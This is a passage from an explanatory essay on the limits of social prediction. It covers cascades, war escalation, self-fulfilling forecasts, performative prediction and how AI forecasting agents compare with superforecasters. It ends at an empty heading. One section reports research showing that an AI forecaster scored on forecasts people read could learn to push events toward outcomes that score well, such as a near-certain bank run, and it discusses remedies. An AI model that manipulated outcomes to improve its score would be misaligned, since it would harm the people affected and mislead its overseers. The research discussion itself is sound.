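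More than half of the variance thus remained unexplained, but this doesn't show how much of the unexplained part was luck. The researchers therefore simulated cascades on an artificial network of seven million accounts, where they could set each post's quality, defined as the average number of further shares that each share produces. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of starting account and quality, eight billion in all, so differences within each set of 1,000 could only be luck.

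If all posts were equally good and the forecaster knew their quality and which accounts started them, R² could reach 0.93 at the quality levels that best match Twitter. When quality varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact quality. In another test, the forecaster had only a noisy estimate of quality, and R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30%. The posts in this test were all equally good, so a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the estimates. The test therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by relying on them.

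A simpler chain, in which each share leads on average to *m* further shares, helps explain why the ceilings fall so quickly. If *m* is below 1, the average chain has 1/(1 − *m*) posts, which is 10 if *m* is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. A small error in judging quality can therefore halve or double the forecast. Luck also matters more for better posts. If the number of further shares from each share follows a Poisson distribution, the number of posts in a chain has a standard deviation of 2 when the average is 2, but 30 when the average is 10. In Music Lab, too, the best songs had the most variable market shares.

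Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit on prediction is not far above the 0.48 of variance their model explained, and is probably lower in markets with poorer data. The first conclusion depends on a simulation they call a dramatic simplification. Better data did help their model improve on an earlier model of Twitter cascades, which had explained only about a third of the variance. But most of the improvement came from the poster's track record, which a first-time author or a new band doesn't have.

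### Once a cascade is under way

Forecasters do much better if they can see how a cascade begins. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos with at least five reshares. A model given data on the first five reshares predicted whether a photo would reach ten. About half did, and the model was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the speed and timing of the early reshares, it was right 78% of the time, and using only the photo's content, 56%. It was also easier to predict whether a photo would go from 25 reshares to 50 than from 5 to 10.

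Cheng and colleagues then looked at photos that different people had posted separately. Some copies of a photo spread much more widely than others, much as the same song's popularity varied across Music Lab worlds. Yet after seeing the start of ten cascades of the same photo, the model correctly picked the eventual largest about half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

This is "peeking" (in terms of the urn, watching some draws first), so it doesn't contradict the Twitter results, which were forecasts made before the tweets began to spread. It can still help a platform decide which spreading posts its staff should check.

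A photo that doubles from five reshares to ten is also still far from being a hit. In the Facebook data, about half the photos that reached a given size went on to double it. To grow from 5 reshares to more than 5,000, a photo must double ten times, and about one in a thousand will. A model that predicts the next doubling correctly four times out of five may be of little use for predicting the tenth. Cheng and colleagues compared cascades that all eventually passed 100 reshares with cascades that all passed 1,000. They found that the first reshares were less informative in the second group about which cascades would outgrow the others.

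### Wars and the rare large event

Outcomes such as cascade sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. War deaths are another example. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823, and 16.6 million for the Second World War, about 2,100 times as many. The curve it fits to the larger wars implies that about 30% of wars that pass a given size also pass ten times that size.

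A few events therefore cause most of the harm, and forecasters have few earlier examples to learn from. Deaths within a single year are also spread very unequally across countries. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times the combined total for Israel and Palestine, which came second.

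A war might become large by starting with heavy fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. To find out which matters most, Clauset and colleagues divided each year's battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 by the previous year's. Increases and decreases by the same factor were about equally likely. In each further year of a war, deaths had roughly a 10% risk of doubling and a 1% risk of rising at least tenfold. A five-year war has four year-to-year changes, so its chance of at least one tenfold rise is about 4%.

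The researchers simulated civil wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of these yearly factors from the historical record. The simulated wars closely matched the sizes of real ones only when the simulation included escalation. The researchers also applied the method to imaginary civil wars beginning in 2025 in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, and most of the forecasts for each country lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths.

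The range is this wide partly because the method uses so little information. It includes nothing about the particular war except a country's population, and Clauset and colleagues expect facts about the fighters and their allies to narrow the range. The yearly data are also rough, because for some wars the source divided the total evenly among the years. But a forecaster who knew much more would still have to predict whether the war will escalate, because missing one tenfold rise would outweigh years of accurate forecasts of ordinary fighting.

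The start of a war is harder still to predict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting competition linked to VIEWS, an early-warning system for political violence. It reports that 87% of country-months have no deaths from the kind of conflict being forecast. In the previous competition, most models scored worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change, and even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places. Predicting where existing wars will remain deadly is easier. The Peace Research Institute Oslo published a forecast that Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria would have the most battle deaths in 2026. The first three were already among the four deadliest places in the 2024–25 figures.

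A single-number forecast can hide the risk of a disaster. Suppose one country is certain to have ten deaths next month, while another has a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected number is ten in both, but only the second country needs an emergency plan. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked the 13 teams in their new competition for probability distributions instead of single numbers.

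Forecasts of rare events are difficult to check. If a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred countries a 1% chance of war, and the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of them will go to war. Until a war began, that forecaster would look alarmist, and one who had given every country a zero chance would have a perfect score.

### What stays predictable

The overall pattern can be regular even when nobody can pick the winners. In every Music Lab world with download counts, success was more unequal than among people who chose independently, so a forecaster could have expected a few songs to dominate without knowing which. Close to half of the Facebook photo cascades doubled in size, at each starting size that Cheng and colleagues tested. Base rates like these are useful as long as conditions stay similar and people don't change their behaviour in response to the forecast.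 Routines are also predictable, which is why phone users were so often in their usual place and why "no change" is a strong forecast for countries at peace.

For totals and averages, a formula shows how much predictability suffers when people's outcomes are linked. If *n* outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

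Adding people shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example of 10,000 people who might move house, a correlation of 0.01 between any two people widens the likely range from 2,910–3,090 movers to roughly 2,100–3,900. A larger population would barely narrow that range in percentage terms. When outcomes have very heavy tails, averages can be unreliable even without correlation. For example, the average number of deaths per war in a century depends largely on whether that century includes a world war.

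The same formula applies to the errors of several forecasts of one event, such as those that Alur and colleagues average. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same news are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of their forecasts leaves at least half the expected squared error of a single forecast.

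## What happens when people react to the forecast?

People who hear a forecast in time can change the event it is about. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. For example, a newspaper that predicts a bank run may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it and leave it half empty.

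*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains the difference by how people respond to what they expect most others to do. "Trackers" do the same, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like the drivers. A believable forecast of what most people will do therefore makes trackers more likely to do it and hermits less likely.

### Can a published forecast still be accurate?

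Suppose a forecaster works out how people will react and corrects the forecast. People will then react to the corrected forecast, which needs another correction, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this endless regress led to the belief that correct public predictions might be impossible in the social sciences. They had answered it in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They proved there that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the predicted quantity has upper and lower limits and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon published a similar answer about election polls in the same year.

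The proof for a single probability is short. Let p be the published probability and R(p) the event's true chance once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. Since a chance must be between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If R(p) varies continuously with p, the difference can't change sign without passing through zero, so R(p) = p for at least one p from 0 to 1. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

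Suppose the true chance of an event is R(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p when the forecaster publishes p, so the event becomes more likely as the published number rises. The forecast is correct when p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.25. Repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to the same number. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, the true chance will be 0.4; publishing 0.4 would make it 0.34, and publishing 0.34 would make it 0.304. Each correction removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.25, so the forecaster can publish 0.25 at once.

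Suppose a riot has a 0.8 chance of happening, but the police will step in and cut the chance to 0.1 if the published forecast reaches 0.5. No single number is accurate, because the true chance is 0.8 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. A forecast just under 0.5 has the smallest error, but it is also the worst for public safety, because the police would not step in. The forecaster can still give accurate information by publishing two numbers, 0.8 if the police do nothing and 0.1 if they step in.

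Jumps like this are most likely when one decision-maker follows a fixed rule. People in a crowd differ in how much risk it takes to make them act, so their total reaction is smoother. If the riot risk fell in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.1 as the forecast rose from 0.45 to 0.55, a forecast of about 0.494 would be accurate. But the reaction would be so steep that publishing 0.48 would result in a true risk of 0.59.

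The theorem also gives the forecaster no way to find R, and Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the first example, if the reaction were 0.1 + 0.8p instead of 0.1 + 0.6p, the accurate forecast would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

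Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in private forecasting. That seems too optimistic, since a public forecaster has to know everything a private one knows and also how people will react. But Palacio-Vera's own model partly supports their conclusion, at least where many people are hermits. If people revise their expectations after each mistake, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully trusts the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement coordinates what people do.

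### Models that change their own data

In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Loan applicants may also learn what the bank's model looks for and change their behaviour to get a better score.

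Perdomo and colleagues describe the feedback with a map from each possible model to the data that would arise if somebody used it. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces. They then define two kinds of good model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all.
- A performatively stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it.

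The stable forecast and the forecast with the best expected score can be far apart. In the example where the true chance is 0.1 + 0.6p, the stable forecast is 0.25, and its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A forecaster who published 0 would lower the true chance to 0.1 and get an expected score of 0.10, the lowest possible. The forecast of 0 is ten percentage points too low, but publishing it makes the outcome predictable enough to improve the score.

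Many companies deal with changing data by retraining their models regularly. Perdomo and colleagues show that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two quantities describe the error measure: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining then leaves at most εβ/γ of the distance to the stable model. For a single probability and squared error, γ/β is 1, so retraining converges if the reaction has a slope of less than 1. The slope of 0.6 in the example meets this condition.

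In the riot example, retraining would alternate between two forecasts forever. If analysts publish a 0.8 chance of a riot one year, the police step in and the true chance falls to 0.1. If they publish 0.1 the next year, the police stay home and the chance returns to 0.8. Each year's data would make the previous year's model look wrong.

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it settles on the model with the highest performative risk. The same happens in an invented example where a forecast of p makes the probability of the event 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, whose expected Brier score of 0.25 is worse than that of any other forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove, however, that with a suitable error measure the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the choice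 between them matters little if people react only weakly.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) describes a similar problem in economics. Governments used statistical relationships from past data to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that these relationships depended on what people expected under the old policy. When the policy changes, people change their expectations and behaviour, and the relationships may no longer hold.

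Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years people expect inflation of 2%, and actual inflation varies randomly around that. Economists will then find that

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

Economists predict from past data that permanent inflation of 6% would lower unemployment to 4%. But once people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment will return to 6%. More data from the same period would only make the economists more confident in the wrong prediction.

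Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions, using features that a new policy wouldn't change, such as their preferences. That helps only if economists get those features right. Economists also can't tell from his argument how much any particular relationship will change. If few people notice a policy, or if they can't respond to it, the old relationship may still give good predictions.

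### When an inaccurate or harmful forecast gets the best score

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score normally gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when the forecast influences the event. For every strictly proper rule, people could react to the forecast in ways that make the best-scoring forecast inaccurate, even if exactly one accurate forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about the reaction, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both accurate and best-scoring.

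Forecasters can also have a reason to prefer one accurate forecast to another. At a fixed point, where publishing a probability p makes the true probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), and lower scores are better. Suppose a bank run would have a 0.5 chance if a newspaper published 0.5, and a 0.95 chance if it published 0.95. The expected scores are 0.25 and 0.0475, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 0.95. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated but would have made the run almost certain. Oesterheld and colleagues give a different bank-run example, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

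This problem need not arise for every AI forecasting agent. If developers train an agent only on past questions, its forecasts cannot change the answers. If they reward it for forecasts that people read before the outcome is known, it might learn, without anyone intending it, to make events more certain.

For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound means that the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half the steepest slope of the reaction. If that slope is 0.1, the error is at most five percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reactions for questions with five possible answers. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as a straight line between the two sets of five numbers. Because random reactions are not a sample of real ones, this average does not show how large the error is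 in practice.

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. But these rules make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained with them might be careless about forecasts near 0.5 and very careful near 0.67. The forecaster would also still prefer some fixed points to others. For questions with three or more answers, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

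Another remedy is to change how developers train the forecaster. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a method that treats the outcome probabilities as given while the training procedure adjusts the forecast. The training then never rewards the forecaster for moving the outcome, which removes the incentive to choose a harmful future. Any forecast it settles on is a fixed point, but which one it reaches depends on things like where training started, so the method doesn't guarantee a good outcome. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

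Earlier proposals tried to remove the forecast's influence by asking an AI what would happen if its forecast had no effect. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but the answer may be wrong for the real world, where people do read the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest that if a model reliably reports fixed points, people could use it only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable.

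### How strongly do people react?

Elections are a well-studied case. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning discourage people from voting. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, given as a share of the vote, a chance of winning, or both. In one version, the candidate was forecast to get 55% of the vote, which corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw only the chance expected 64.6%.

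In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Each player could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised their team's chance of winning, and then won $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the stated chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

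Real elections differ from this game, since many people vote out of habit or duty. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He agreed that forecasts stated as chances of winning give people an exaggerated idea of the margin, but did not know whether that could swing an election. The psychologists Urminsky and Shen had found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, and Urminsky reported in a reply to Gelman that they still found none when they combined four studies with 854 people. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect, and people who say they intend to vote may not do so.

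Field experiments give mixed results on whether making an election seem close raises turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave people polls that made a real election look close or not close. The polls changed people's beliefs but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little effect. They caution that this evidence depends on how much the polls really changed beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report that messages designed to make an election seem closer do raise turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite a much larger effect in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Those voters had much firmer information than a forecast made weeks earlier could provide.

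A fall in turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other. In the voting game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that being ahead discouraged people more than being behind, though they argue that Democrats saw more of these forecasts in 2016. If a candidate led by 52% to 48%, and a forecast kept 3% of the leader's supporters at home but none of the other side's, the lead would shrink from 4 points to about 2.5. Urminsky points out that in a very close race, where a few missing votes could matter, the forecast is near 50% and misleads people less. In a lopsided race it misleads them more, but far more of them would have to stay at home to change the winner.

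Forecasts may also affect whom people vote for. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute among researchers over whether early leaders usually extend their lead or lose some of it. A forecaster who wanted to correct for this effect would therefore not know whether to raise or lower the leader's chance of winning.

In many other cases, forecasters can ignore reactions. The families in the Fragile Families Challenge never saw the predictions about them, so the poor results can't be due to self-defeating forecasts. Reactions also matter little when people have no means of changing the outcome, or when few of them hear the forecast. If the slope of the reaction is 0.02, moving the published forecast by 50 percentage points changes the true chance by only one percentage point. The slope could be much larger for an agent that advises millions of people or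 acts on its own forecasts. A good record from private tests would then be weak evidence that its forecasts will be accurate in use.

### Can a society predict what it will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is closed to forecasters even if they keep their forecasts secret. His target was "historicism", by which he meant theories that claim to foretell the stages of history, including Marxism as he understood it. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted such theories on purely logical grounds. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, gives the core of the argument:

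1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A forecaster in 1900 could not have foreseen the politics of the Cold War without knowing about nuclear fission.

The second premise needs more defence. Predicting the full content of a discovery amounts to making it. Anyone who could have stated the theory of relativity in 1900, with good reasons for believing it, would have discovered it then. Popper added that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, and he extended this claim to societies of predictors. The claim applies only to forecasters inside the society, because an outside observer who already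 knew more could predict what the society was about to find.

The main objection is that the conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Forecasters often don't need to know the content of a discovery. They can use decades of falling prices to predict that batteries will get cheaper, without knowing which chemistry will lower the price. They can also give a 20% chance that researchers will find a cure for some disease within ten years, and later check whether a large set of such forecasts was well calibrated. Many social outcomes, such as next year's school enrolment, barely depend on new discoveries.

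Popper accepted that his argument still allowed many social predictions, including economic ones about what will happen under stated conditions. He also favoured piecemeal reform over grand plans. The argument is strongest against detailed forecasts of the distant future, because discoveries that nobody can yet describe will have had time to change what people want and can do.

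## How good are AI forecasting agents at world events, and how much room is left?

Researchers have scored human forecasts of elections, wars and economic events for decades, so AI forecasting agents can be compared with people. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend will continue.

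When an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and found that a small group, whom they called superforecasters, kept outperforming the rest. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 paper that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

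Expertise in a subject does not reliably bring the same advantage. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (The Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received past data and then predicted trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that repeats the historical average, or than the pooled guesses of members of the public. Beating subject experts is therefore not enough to show that an AI agent forecasts well. Most recent tests compare agents with superforecasters or professionals chosen for their past accuracy.

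### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Mellers is a scientific adviser, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems. It has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from templates and regularly updated figures, such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events.

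The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several language models make forecasts, and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final probability. On market questions, it scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, a preliminary ranking placed 17 systems ahead of the superforecasters.

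"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good", because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

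The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. In an invented example, suppose the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where a reference forecaster scored 0.16, and an AI later scored 0.09 on questions where the same reference forecaster scored 0.13. The AI has the better raw score, but the superforecasters beat the reference by more (0.06 against 0.04). The adjustment works only if the reference forecaster was equally good both times, and the Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

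Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) raises further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its points are strong. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The company adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters answered them without preparation.

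Its most important objection is that systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gave some systems the current market price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying a good market is a sensible way to get a good score, but it gives no new information to anyone who can look up the price. The score is also little evidence of how well the system would forecast a question without a market. Nobody has established how much the leading systems of 2026 rely on market prices.

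Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market, largely because it consulted the market's forecasts. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI was at times below 90%. Good Judgment presents this as superior judgment. But all three expected the cut, and one event cannot show whether 100% was a better forecast than 92%. The superforecasters would have received the worst possible score if the Federal Reserve had not cut rates.

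### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval, in which AI agents ("bots") and a team of ten paid professionals answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events due between January and May.

Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

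100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives the average score for each season. To illustrate the size of each average, it also gives the probability the bots would have assigned to the actual outcome if the professionals had assigned it 70%.

| Season | Ten best bots against professionals | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
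|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better, but it is not good evidence of equality either. Those two numbers imply a margin of error of about six points in each direction, and a six-point lead is roughly the difference between giving 70% and 66% to the outcome that occurred. The spring result was more precise, and Metaculus gives its 95% confidence interval as −4.87 to 2.37. Both seasons are compatible with a modest lead for either side, but not with anything like the 20-point gap of a year earlier.

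In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027, and by the summer the best bots had already nearly caught up. But when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

The bots did much worse when Wilson pooled all 274, scoring −12.08. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten. A large pool includes many weak bots, and the others may share the same errors. Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for linked outcomes given earlier, averaging three such forecasts would leave about 85% of a single forecast's expected squared error.

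Spiro's conclusion that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise" is somewhat too strong, because part of the correlation between their errors comes from the outcomes rather than the models. If two people independently answer 50% to every question, their errors are identical, since both are wrong by the same amount whatever happens. A surprising outcome pushes the errors of any two sensible forecasters in the same direction, and only the correlation beyond that reflects shared bias. Even so, consulting a second model adds little in practice.

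### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is an open seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres, and how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat those of four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

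The result shows that a cheap agent can now beat nearly everyone in a large field of interested people. It is weaker evidence that AI is better than the best human forecasters, because not all of them enter. The scoring also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favours an agent that can check every question every day over people who have less time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. He is a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, so one might expect him to give the tournaments more weight. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

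He changed his mind partly because of how much research an agent can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville estimates that an agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Agents are therefore valuable even if they are no more accurate than human forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

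### Trading profits

Some founders of forecasting companies point to a harder test, making money from people who disagree with them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recounts meeting one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The Hindustan Times gives the Kalshi figure as $1.94 million. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) repeats the Kalshi story and reports that one of that company's founders predicts AI systems will soon dominate these markets.

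These claims come from companies that sell forecasts and had good results to publicize. A bettor with no skill who trades at fair prices has at most a one-in-55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, because fair bets leave the expected total unchanged. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if this trader had been chosen in advance, but the journalists noticed the trader because the return was among the highest in Kalshi's history, and millions of people use such markets. A trader can also profit by reading an announcement a few minutes before everyone else, which takes speed more than foresight. FutureSearch's reported gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio is more modest, and the record is too short to prove much.

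### Why nearly all the tests are short

All these tests favour questions that will be settled within weeks or months. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers about four months. Researchers can't score a forecast until the question is settled, and people who bet on a prediction market want their money back soon. Developers also replace agents so quickly that nobody will still be using an agent by the time its ten-year forecasts can be scored.

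To test FutureSearch's agent, Alexander asked it for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. Preseen's agent gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, since an answer of 60% would have been suspect. But all three could have relied on the same published facts and made the same mistake, and we can't check the forecasts until 2040.

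Old forecasts could fill the gap, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), also by Alexander, mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts as the exception, but that study covers only human forecasters. Developers can instead ask an agent about past events while withholding later information, but the model can still learn the answers from its training data or find them when it searches.

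Accuracy probably falls as forecasts reach further ahead, as it did for the human forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study, but nobody knows how fast it falls for AI agents. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, though he acknowledges that nobody has tested this rigorously. Agents that rely on base rates may have particular trouble when those rates change. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts think the forecasters made one large mistake about a single trend and repeated it across many related questions, while others take the errors as a sign that the usual method fails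 in this field. Either way, an agent's good record on a few months of ordinary news is a poor guide to how it would do over a decade of rapid change.

### Were people already near the limit?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that AI far surpasses people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, while most real tasks do not. In forecasting, they think the irreducible error is high and trained people are already close to it.

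The 2026 results neither refute nor confirm this prediction. It allows for parity, but an AI that was about to overtake people would also reach parity first, and the bots' scores were still rising steeply in the year before they drew level. None of the tests matches the prediction closely. Many questions are about prices, sport or the weather, the superforecasters on ForecastBench mostly worked alone, and no test gave a human team time to deliberate with good software. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. Without an agreed margin, a small but steady AI lead wouldn't settle the question.

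De Neufville's experience counts against one step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He had thought that hard-to-explain judgment was central to forecasting, but came to suspect that people often use it because proper analysis would take too long. If so, speed matters more in forecasting than they suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a person with an AI research assistant gets the same benefit. But if the assistant does most of the analysis, a draw between the assisted person and the AI is weak evidence about the limits of human forecasting.

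### Alexander's anchors

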